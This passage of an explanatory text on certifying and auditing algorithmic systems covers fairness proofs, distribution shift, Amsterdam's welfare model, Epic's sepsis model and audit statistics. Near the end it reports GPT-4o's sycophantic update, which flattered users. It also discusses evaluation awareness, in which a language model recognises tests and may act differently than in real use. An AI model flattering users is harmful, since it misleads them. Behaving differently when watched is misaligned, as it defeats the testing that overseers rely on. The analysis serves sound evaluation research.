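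If the model passes, the regulator signs the fingerprint together with ε, δ and the definition of fairness. When someone later asks the company for a decision, a second secure computation returns both the decision and the fingerprint of the model that made it. If the company has swapped models, the fingerprint won't match the one the regulator signed. Segal and colleagues estimate that this check adds about 25% overhead to computing the decision securely.

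The test was applied to models trained on six data sets, with ε and δ both set to 0.05. Only two passed, one that predicted gender from photographs of celebrities and one that sorted coloured handwritten digits. Three others had measured gaps below the limit but too few test cases to pass. The sixth, which predicted income, had a gap of 0.108 between men and women.

The researchers also retrained a model that predicted gender from photographs of Black and white people, using fewer examples from the smallest group. Accuracy fell only from 89.8% to 88.6%, which a buyer looking only at accuracy would hardly notice, but the fairness gap rose from 0.012 to 0.093. The result also depended on which fairness measure was used. The celebrity model passed on error rates but failed on selection rates, with a gap of 0.083.

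The guarantee depends on keeping the test cases secret, because a model could memorise known cases and behave fairly only on those. Fresh labelled data are expensive, so Segal and colleagues also tried randomly rotating public images, cropping them or blanking out parts after the company had fixed its model. They then tried to fool this test with a model that behaved fairly only on images close to the known ones. Making the gap small enough reduced the model's accuracy from 91.4% to 81.9%. This result is encouraging, but the method assumes that fair and unfair models respond differently to altered images, and the researchers could not determine exactly where to set the pass mark.

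In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that a provider who knows the test data in advance can defeat many cryptographic certification schemes. They propose that the provider commit to its model first, and that the auditor then draw fresh test cases that are independent of both the model and its training data.

#### Calculating fairness for an assumed population

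A certifier can also calculate selection rates from a mathematical description of the applicants instead of using test cases. FairSquare, a research tool from 2017, took this approach, as did later tools.

Suppose the cashier tool selects for interview everyone with at least two years' experience at a till. The certifier assumes that experience is spread evenly between 0 and 4 years in group A, and between 0 and 3.2 years in group B. The tool then selects half of group A and 37.5% (1.2/3.2) of group B, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.75. This ratio has no sampling error, because it is calculated from the assumed distributions. But if experience in group B in fact runs up to 3.5 years, the tool selects 43% (1.5/3.5) of that group, and the ratio rises to 0.86, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

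The calculation is much harder for a neural network, and much of the recent work instead proves that the model treats nearly identical people alike. One such system, FairProof, gives each person a zero-knowledge proof that the model's decision about them was fair in this sense. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) reports that FairProof took about four minutes per decision for a network with only 130 parameters, or fitted numbers.

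*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026) presents PANDA, a system that handles far larger networks. It builds on CROWN, an existing method for proving that no small change to a given input would alter the result. CROWN starts with a range for each entry on the form, such as one month either side of the experience an applicant stated. It then works through the network layer by layer, calculating an upper and a lower limit for each intermediate value. Where the network applies a curved function, CROWN bounds the curve between two straight lines, which are easier to calculate with. If the final score for "interview" is higher than the score for "reject" even in the worst case, every form within those ranges leads to an interview.

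PANDA first runs CROWN normally, then proves in zero knowledge that the limits CROWN found are valid. This takes less computation than proving every step of the search for those limits. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, PANDA produces a proof in five minutes, and verifying it takes ten seconds. A hospital could use PANDA to prove, without revealing the model, that a typing error in a patient's symptoms would not change her predicted risk.

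Each such proof covers only the inputs close to one particular input, so it doesn't give selection rates for groups. The cashier tool could treat every pair of nearly identical applicants alike and still select 50% of group A and 30% of group B for interviews, because applicants in the two groups tend to fill in their forms differently.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, return to group rates. Their system needs only summary statistics about the population, which might come from a census. For each input, it uses the difference between the two groups' averages (d) and the furthest that anyone lies from their own group's average (r). In a logistic regression, which adds up the inputs multiplied by weights (w) and converts the total into a probability, the gap in selection rates is at most

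0.25 × |sum of w × d| + 0.5 × sum of |w| × r.

FairZK proves the value of this limit in zero knowledge, and a similar formula covers neural networks. The proof took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters.

The limit is too loose to guarantee anything. Suppose a model has one input, years worked at a till, with a weight of 1. If the groups' averages differ by 0.2 years and nobody is more than three years from their group's average, the limit is 0.05 + 1.5 = 1.55, but a gap between two rates can never exceed 1. Nearly all of the 1.55 comes from the second term, which is calculated as if everyone were as far from their group's average as the most extreme person. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the measured gaps never exceeded 0.25, but the proved limits ranged from 1.17 to more than 2,000.

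The researchers acknowledge this and suggest using the limit as a score for comparing models of the same design. Within each data set and type of model they tested, fairer models got lower scores. A regulator might use the score to choose between two versions of a hiring tool, but could not use it to certify that either meets the four-fifths rule.

### The training run

Results in cryptographic theory imply that a developer could hide behaviour in a finished model so that no practical inspection would find it. That is one reason to want evidence about how the developer made the model.

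*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a proof that a provider correctly trained a model on a data set it had committed to, which reveals nothing else about the model or the data. If the lender committed to bought records for the South and supplied such a proof, it could not later pretend that those records came from its own loans, because a court could open the commitment and check.

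These proofs take a lot of computation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is far harder to prove than a single decision, because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the ones before, and it often involves random choices. In a system called ZkAudit, the provider first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask for any calculation on the committed material, such as a count of training records from each group, and receive a proof that the answer is correct.

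Confidential-PROFITT reduces the computation needed by handling only decision trees and collections of them. It proves that the provider built the tree under a fairness constraint, while keeping the tree and the data secret. Franzese and colleagues list its running time as 0.0005 seconds, but point out two gaps. The provider chooses the data, so it can pick an easy set on which the constraint holds. The provider also needs another proof for every decision to show that it is still using the certified tree.

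Their own system, OATH, works with any model that produces a score, and its checks continue after release. In the first phase, the provider trains its model as it likes, then sets a score threshold for each group to bring the groups' selection rates close together on a data set it chooses. It commits to the model and the data and proves in zero knowledge that the gap between those rates is below a public limit. With a logistic regression and 45,222 records, this took 156 seconds.

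In the second phase, people apply, and each gets a decision in about a quarter of a second. Each applicant's computer sends the auditor a commitment to the form and the result. In the third phase, the provider proves that the gap in all recorded decisions is below the limit. The auditor then picks some decisions at random from each group, and the provider must prove that the certified model made them and that they match the applicants' commitments.

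If a provider's cheating has changed the measured gap by ε, and the auditor checks n decisions per group, the chance of catching the provider is at least 1 − (1 − ε/2)ⁿ. With 1,000 checks per group, a provider that has changed the gap by 0.01 escapes less than 0.7% of the time. With 3,800, it escapes at most about five times in a billion. The number of checks doesn't need to grow with the number of applicants, so the auditing work per decision falls as more people apply.

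OATH can thus catch a provider that certifies a model as fair on convenient data, but only once the model has made real decisions, since the first phase alone would miss it. The separate thresholds could also cause legal trouble, because the system must use each applicant's group to make the decision. Kroll and colleagues note that the law often presumes such use is harmful, even where it would make outcomes fairer.

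The published times for large networks are rough. Franzese and colleagues estimate that OATH would take 9.7 seconds per decision for a network with 42.5 million parameters, but they did not run it on one. Zhang and colleagues give the time for an OATH proof on a much smaller network, with 62,000 parameters, as 343,000 seconds, or about four days.

For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests the finished model instead of proving the training run. The provider commits to the model, and the auditor then chooses text to test it on. The provider runs the model on this text and proves the result, which might be a measure of accuracy, fairness or safety. Because the proof covers only this test, the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long training took. Producing the proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking it takes less than half a second. Luck and colleagues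 recommend this order, with the commitment before the test.

| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | The provider trained a tree under a fairness constraint, on data it chose | Decision trees and forests | 0.0005 seconds |
| FairProof | One decision treats similar people alike | 130 parameters | About 4 minutes per decision |
| OATH | The gap between groups is small on chosen data, and later on real decisions | 42.5 million parameters | 9.7 seconds per decision (estimate) |
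| PANDA | Small changes to one input don't change the result | 2.9 million parameters | 5 minutes |
| FairZK | An upper limit on the gap between groups, given population statistics | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Test results of a committed language model | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

The times are not directly comparable, since the systems prove different things on different computers. But the largest models in the table have the weaker kinds of proof, about test results or loose limits. Nobody in these studies proved that the full training of a large model was fair.

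Even a complete proof of training would not solve the main problem in the previous section. The maker of the health tool could have proved that it trained its model correctly on accurate records, but the label would still have been cost.

### What every fairness certificate assumes

Each way of certifying group fairness takes some description of the applicants as given. Segal and colleagues use test cases, FairSquare uses a mathematical model of the population, FairZK uses a table of statistics, and OATH initially uses a data set that the provider picks. A certificate needs such a description because any tool that accepts some forms and rejects others would be unfair for some possible population. If everyone in group A submitted a form it accepts and everyone in group B submitted one it rejects, the ratio of group B's acceptance rate to group A's would be zero. As Zhang and colleagues point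 out, only a trivial model, such as one that accepts everybody or decides at random, is fair no matter who applies.

So a certificate is only as reliable as the match between the tested cases and the actual ones. The usual measure of a mismatch is the total variation distance. This is the largest difference, over all sets of forms, between the probability that a tested applicant submits a form from the set and the probability that an actual applicant does. It is also the smallest share of the tested applicants one would have to replace for both groups to submit each form equally often.

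A fixed model selects a fixed set of forms, and a group's selection rate is the probability that one of its members hands in a form from that set. If p is the certified rate and t is the distance for that group, the actual rate therefore lies between p − t and p + t.

Suppose a certifier finds that the cashier tool selects 50% of group A and 48% of group B, a ratio of 0.96. Suppose also that the distance between tested and actual applicants is 0.05 in each group. In every 1,000 applicants from group A, 50 whom the tool would reject may be replaced by 50 whom it selects, raising the selection rate to 55%. The reverse may happen in group B, lowering its rate to 43%. The ratio would then be 0.43/0.55, or 0.78, which is below the four-fifths line even though the tool's weights have not changed.

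This is the worst case, and most changes of that size would do less damage. The certifier can also work backwards to find how large a mismatch can be while the certificate still holds. If A has the higher certified rate, the ratio is certain to stay at 0.8 or above as long as the distance in each group is no more than (rate of B − 0.8 × rate of A)/1.8. For rates of 0.50 and 0.48, this limit is 0.044.

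Certificates are much more fragile for systems that select few people, such as tools that pick a small share of patients for extra care or of welfare claims for investigation. If the certified rates were 10% and 9.6%, the ratio would again be 0.96, but the largest safe distance would be only 0.009. Replacing one applicant in a hundred could push the ratio below 0.8. With a distance of 0.05 in each group, the rates could become 15% and 4.6%, for a ratio of 0.31.

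Error rates depend on the right answers as well as on the application forms. If cashiers' work changes so that different people do well at it, the tool's error rates can change even if the same people apply and the tool selects the same ones.

The certifier can't measure the distance before release, because the actual applicants haven't applied yet. It can only argue that they will resemble the tested ones, or test the model on several plausible populations and report the worst ratio. Once people apply, counting how many from each group the tool selects is simpler than estimating the distance.

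### The case for certifying anyway

Auditing and monitoring can check a system's decisions only after it has made them, which is a strong reason to examine the system before release when a bad decision would be hard to reverse. Legal schemes such as the European Union's conformity assessment are based on this reasoning. Kroll and colleagues describe a radiation machine that won approval for use on patients based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug allowed unsafe doses, which led to six accidents and three deaths. A proof that the dose could never exceed a set limit would have been more useful than any later count of injuries.

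A test before release could also have detected the health tool's fault, since hospitals already held the medical records that Obermeyer and colleagues later used. But the certifier would have had to think of comparing scores with illness as well as cost. A wrong choice of label can be detected in advance because it doesn't depend on how applicants change over time.

The other advantage is that a certificate can bind the provider to one version, which a signature on paper doesn't do without some technical check. Many US states and counties require voting software to be certified before an election, but Kroll and colleagues report that officials often used updated, uncertified versions under pressure to add features or fix bugs. With a published commitment, or a signed fingerprint like the one Segal and colleagues use, anyone checking the machines could have detected the change.

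The voting officials' reasons show the drawbacks of requiring a new certificate for every change. A known bug may stay in place until the certifier has finished, and a company may put off an update that would make its model fairer. Some systems change too often for this to work. Spam filters have to change as spammers do, and some models adjust themselves after every decision, so a certificate for the morning's version may not apply by the afternoon.

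When a system can remain unchanged for a while, the fixed version also helps anyone who later examines its decisions. If the cashier tool's maker has committed to each version and kept a copy, an applicant can dispute a rejection from two years ago, and an auditor can run her form through the version used at the time.

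## Why models that pass their tests behave differently in use

A system that hasn't been updated can still give different results when the applicants or their circumstances change. Staff and applicants may also react to the scores. Providers update some systems after testing, and other systems behave differently in tests than outside them.

### People who differ from the test cases

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and decides whether to refer it to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart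 Check, a learned model to do the initial review in place of the caseworker. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including whether the applicant had applied for or received benefits before, her total assets and the number of addresses on file. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Dutch Algorithm Register, also lists income and housing situation. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

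The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input, showing how many points each value adds or subtracts, and then sums the points. Some versions also include curves for pairs of inputs. Anyone with the curves can see how much a third address contributed to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results, using code the city released and tests the city ran on its own records for the journalists. These are the figures for the original model.

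| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the whole group that it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share it flagged among people not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city judged fairness by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones. By the last row, Dutch applicants fared worse, since a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The second and third rows together imply that 47% of the Dutch applications in these data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were worth investigating. When the rates are that far apart, the measures conflict, as they did for the cashier tool.

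The model did worse when people were grouped in other ways. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before releasing a model. Those errors affected women and Dutch nationals more.

The city reweighted the training data to correct the bias by nationality, counting some cases more than others. Suppose 45 of 100 Western applicants in the data and 60 of 100 non-Western ones have the label "worth investigating", or 52.5% overall. A common method divides the overall rate by each group's rate, so each Western case with the label counts as 52.5/45, or 1.17 cases, and each non-Western one as 52.5/60, or 0.875. Cases without the label get weights of 0.86 and 1.19 respectively. The weighted rate is then 52.5% in both groups,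 so raising scores for an input that only indicates nationality doesn't improve the model's fit to the weighted data.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and that gap widened too. Still, the model had passed on the measure the city had chosen, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

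The live pilot took place in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports and from April to July according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking out applications that deserved investigation. Its earlier biases had both reversed, so that it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

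The excess of flags arose because more than half of the training cases had the label "worth investigating", while caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of the welfare population. Statisticians call this label shift, which means that the share of cases with a given right answer changes, but cases with the same answer look as they did before. In symbols, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not, where x is the form and y is the right answer.

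Label shift makes scores too high by an amount one can calculate. A score of 0.56, read as a probability, means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. The corrected odds are 1.27 times the odds of a positive case in use (0.07/0.93, or 0.075), divided by the odds in training (about 1). That comes to 0.096, a probability of roughly 9%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of deserving it, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The calculation is rough, because the 7% is the share of applications caseworkers flagged, not the share they should have flagged. But it agrees with Lighthouse Reports, which concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

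A higher threshold would not explain why the bias reversed. Chance may account for part of it. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, about the share in the earlier figures. With a 22% gap, it would have wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women. If the model treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 13. If the model wrongly flagged a much larger share of the men, chance would be a poor explanation for the same 22% gap.

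The applicants may also have been different. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, while people with the same inputs have the same outcomes as before. The city had balanced the groups in its records of past investigations. If more Dutch women with several past addresses applied in 2023, the same model would flag more of them, whatever weights the city had used in training. The total variation bound in the previous section limits how far such a change can move a selection rate, but using it requires knowing how different the applicants are, which the model's curves, though readable, could not show.

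### Did the tests fail, or did the pilot succeed?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned officials before the pilot that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fairness for other groups, such as women with a migration background. He thought the city had applied every tool that experts on responsible AI recommend to a fundamentally bad idea. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, called for an end to the project. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

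On this reading, the tests misled the city, and the bias test misled it most because the model passed. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that the team could continue because the model was fair.

The other reading is that the pilot worked as intended. The city had decided beforehand to judge the model on bias and on how well it found problem applications. When the model fell short on both, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. In the earlier national child care benefits scandal, in which the government also used an algorithm to look for fraud, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

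Both readings can be right, because the pre-release tests were a poor forecast but the pilot worked as a safeguard. The tests were wrong about both accuracy and bias. Applicants in the pilot faced real investigations, though, and the pilot could reveal only problems the city looked for. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often in the pilot, and the city later said that its bias analysis hadn't considered whether applicants had children. The model's earlier pass is also in some doubt, since the city could not fully reproduce its own results when it reran the tests for the journalists.

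Stopping also had a drawback that the city could not measure, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot and there was no side-by-side comparison. Some of the team wanted to test for another 12 months. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that ending the pilot was a decision to return to caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals the city had measured but not corrected.

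### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Amsterdam built its own model and could test it on its own residents, but hospitals often buy models that a supplier has tested elsewhere. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

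Developers usually report the accuracy of such a model as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a random patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the same model, tested on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

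The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, according to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. It identified just 7% of the patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time.

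Differences between patients explain only part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic counted a stay as sepsis if the hospital billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies, and left out alerts that came after staff had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not useful to hospitals or patients. Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients. That may be so, but many hospitals would also have used it uncalibrated, and calibration would not have made up for predicting the wrong outcome.

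Performance also varied between hospitals when researchers used the same method at each one. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. Epic developed the model on data from three organisations, and its accuracy elsewhere depended on how common sepsis was and how complicated the patients' illnesses were.

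### Conditions that change

A model can also become less accurate in the hospital where it was tested. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* reports that an analysis by STAT, a medical news outlet, found that the predictive value of Epic's algorithm dropped significantly over time.

A model's performance can drop when people change how they record data. In October 2015, US hospitals moved to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes. The patients had not changed, but new records no longer contained the codes that existing models had learned from.

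In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x), changes, so people with the same inputs now have different outcomes than before. Suppose a welfare office refuses anyone with more than €7,000 in savings, and its model has learned to flag applicants who have €8,000. If the government raises the limit to €10,000, those applicants become entitled to benefits, but the model still flags them. Comparing new forms with old ones, a common way to detect drift, would not reveal the problem, because the forms look the same as before.

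Concept shift can harm one group more than another. If most applicants with €8,000 are pensioners, the new limit turns correct flags on pensioners into false ones and barely changes everyone else's error rate.

### Staff and applicants who react

Epic's first sepsis model used orders for antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the patient's score goes up, and the model seems to have predicted what the doctor already suspected. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, by changing only which scores they counted.

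| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before staff took any step towards treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. An alert is most useful before that first order, but the model did no better than chance at that stage. A hospital that looked only at the top row would have thought the model was excellent.

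After release, the model also changes what staff do, and this affects its measured accuracy. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients who trigger an alert would develop sepsis without early treatment, and doctors respond in time to prevent 15 of those cases. Only the other 15 patients develop sepsis, so only 15 of the 100 alerts appear correct in the records. Measured accuracy has halved, although the model is as good as it was and patients are better off.

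People's reactions to a model can also make it look better than it is. Under a widely used definition, a patient has sepsis if there are signs of organ failure and staff have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason. The patient is then recorded as a sepsis case and the alert as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, acknowledge this risk in their results. They think the distortion was probably limited, because sepsis rates at their hospitals did not change after the new model arrived and because it replaced an older one that already sent alerts.

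Applicants also react if they find out what affects their scores. If they learn that the cashier tool marks down an eight-month gap between jobs, some will stretch their dates to cover it. The gap then becomes a weaker sign of who would do well, and the tool penalises mainly the applicants who were honest about it. A test on old application forms could not have shown this, because those applicants had no reason to hide a gap.

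### Updates

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubtful ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that its automated evaluations of a model update looked good and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company released the update.

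Among other changes, OpenAI had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this weakened a signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial with users was unlikely to catch the fault, because people tend to like flattery and the trial measured roughly what the training had rewarded. An audit of the health tool against cost would have had a similar problem, because cost was the label used to train it.

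Other updates are improvements. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model to customers in August 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. It also replaced the model's weighted sum of inputs with a collection of decision trees, and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients.

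Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. To compare the health systems, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
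|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 38.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44.2% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 71.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60.3% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version's AUC at the same four systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second version did better at all four. The researchers also found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from differences in sepsis rates.

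The new version still works better at some hospitals than others. It did best where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, probably because infections that patients bring with them are easier to predict than ones they catch on a ward. The right threshold also varied widely. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. And the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the comparison left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

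The second version's measured performance depends on what the evaluator counts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran this version on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, without showing staff the scores. They first took one score per stay, as most evaluations do. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one.

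They then judged the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed each one within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-stay method gives a higher AUC partly because it doesn't count false alarms that come long before a patient develops sepsis, and partly because most other patients have short stays, which leave less time to trigger an alert.

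Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for a while after one goes off, so that staff don't learn to ignore them. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.53, because an early false alarm could mute a later correct one. The hospitals in the simulation had not tuned the model. At the four hospital systems that had tuned it, individual scores predicted sepsis in the following 12 hours with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85, but staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in that time.

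An improved version helps only the hospitals that install it. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the pollution controls fully on for the test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that, in normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road.

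Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour into the software. A large language model may notice the signs of a test without anyone intending it to, for instance because the scenario is too neat or the people in it are obviously invented. This is called evaluation awareness, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines as an AI system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it.

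The newest models now often consider that they might be being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. Its article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems in use are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

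A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, and if it does, a clean test record is much weaker evidence than it seems. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, and those runs are representative of ordinary use, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if it suspected a test in 960 of the runs and behaved well for that reason, only the other 40 are informative, and they rule out only rates above about 7% with the same confidence.

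It matters how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes what it does. Anthropic's auditors examined records of Mythos 5.2's behaviour in tests, using tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of the records, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema credits the company with measuring this and admitting that it reduces confidence in the results, but complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The awareness could have made the model more careful, or more willing to do something harmful because it thought nobody real would suffer.

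A tester can estimate the size of the effect by running the same task with and without the signs that it is a test, although a model may respond to signs the tester has missed. The West Virginia researchers avoided this problem by testing the cars on the road.

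## Auditing the decisions of a system in use

The West Virginia researchers found out what Volkswagen's cars emitted without needing the software. An auditor can study a learned system similarly, by examining the decisions it has made about real people or its answers to test cases. This works even if nobody understands the model. But the auditor needs enough cases, and has to know that the system treats the cases she sees the same way it treats all others.

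### How an audit works

An auditor starts with a standard that the decisions can meet or fail. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) derives this standard from a law, which is turned into a list of written criteria that are each checked. For the cashier tool, a criterion might be that the disparate impact ratio for interviews is at least 0.8. The auditor should write the criterion down before she sees any results. The cashier tool was calibrated but had unequal selection rates, so an auditor who chose the measure afterwards could pass or fail the tool as she liked.

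She then needs decisions to examine. The chain's records show how the tool treated real applicants. If the chain won't share them, she can submit made-up applications. Suppose she sends 500 pairs of forms that are identical except that one mentions a men's football team and the other a women's team. In 30 pairs the tool selects only the form with the men's team, in 10 only the form with the women's team, and in the rest it treats both forms alike. If the team made no difference on average, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 450. Such test queries isolate the effect of one detail, which is hard to do with records. They don't measure the selection rates of real applicants, who differ in many other ways.

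An auditor comparing groups has to know who belongs to each. Many applicants leave questions about sex and ethnicity blank. The auditor can guess from names or addresses, but wrong guesses make the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose two groups of equal size have selection rates of 50% and 30%, and she puts one person in ten from each group in the other. She will measure rates of 48% and 32%, with a ratio of 0.67 instead of 0.60.

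The next step is to estimate the ratio and how far chance could have moved it. If the tool selects a of the m people in one group and b of the n people in the other, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

√(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n).

The cashier tool selected 120 of 400 applicants in group B and 300 of 600 in group A, so the ratio of the selection rates is 0.6. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is 0.087, which gives the ratio a 95% range of 0.51 to 0.71, entirely below 0.8. With a tenth as many applicants and the same selection rates, the range would be 0.35 to 1.03, and the auditor could not rule out equal rates.

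Finally, the auditor reports the result with the counts behind each rate, so that another auditor can redo the arithmetic. She also reports the number of people whose group she doesn't know, and the dates and version of the tool that the audit covers.

### How many cases an audit needs

An auditor can work out the number of cases in advance. Suppose the true selection rates are 50% and 40%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rates are really equal. The number of cases she needs from each group is

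(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)²,

or about 385. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

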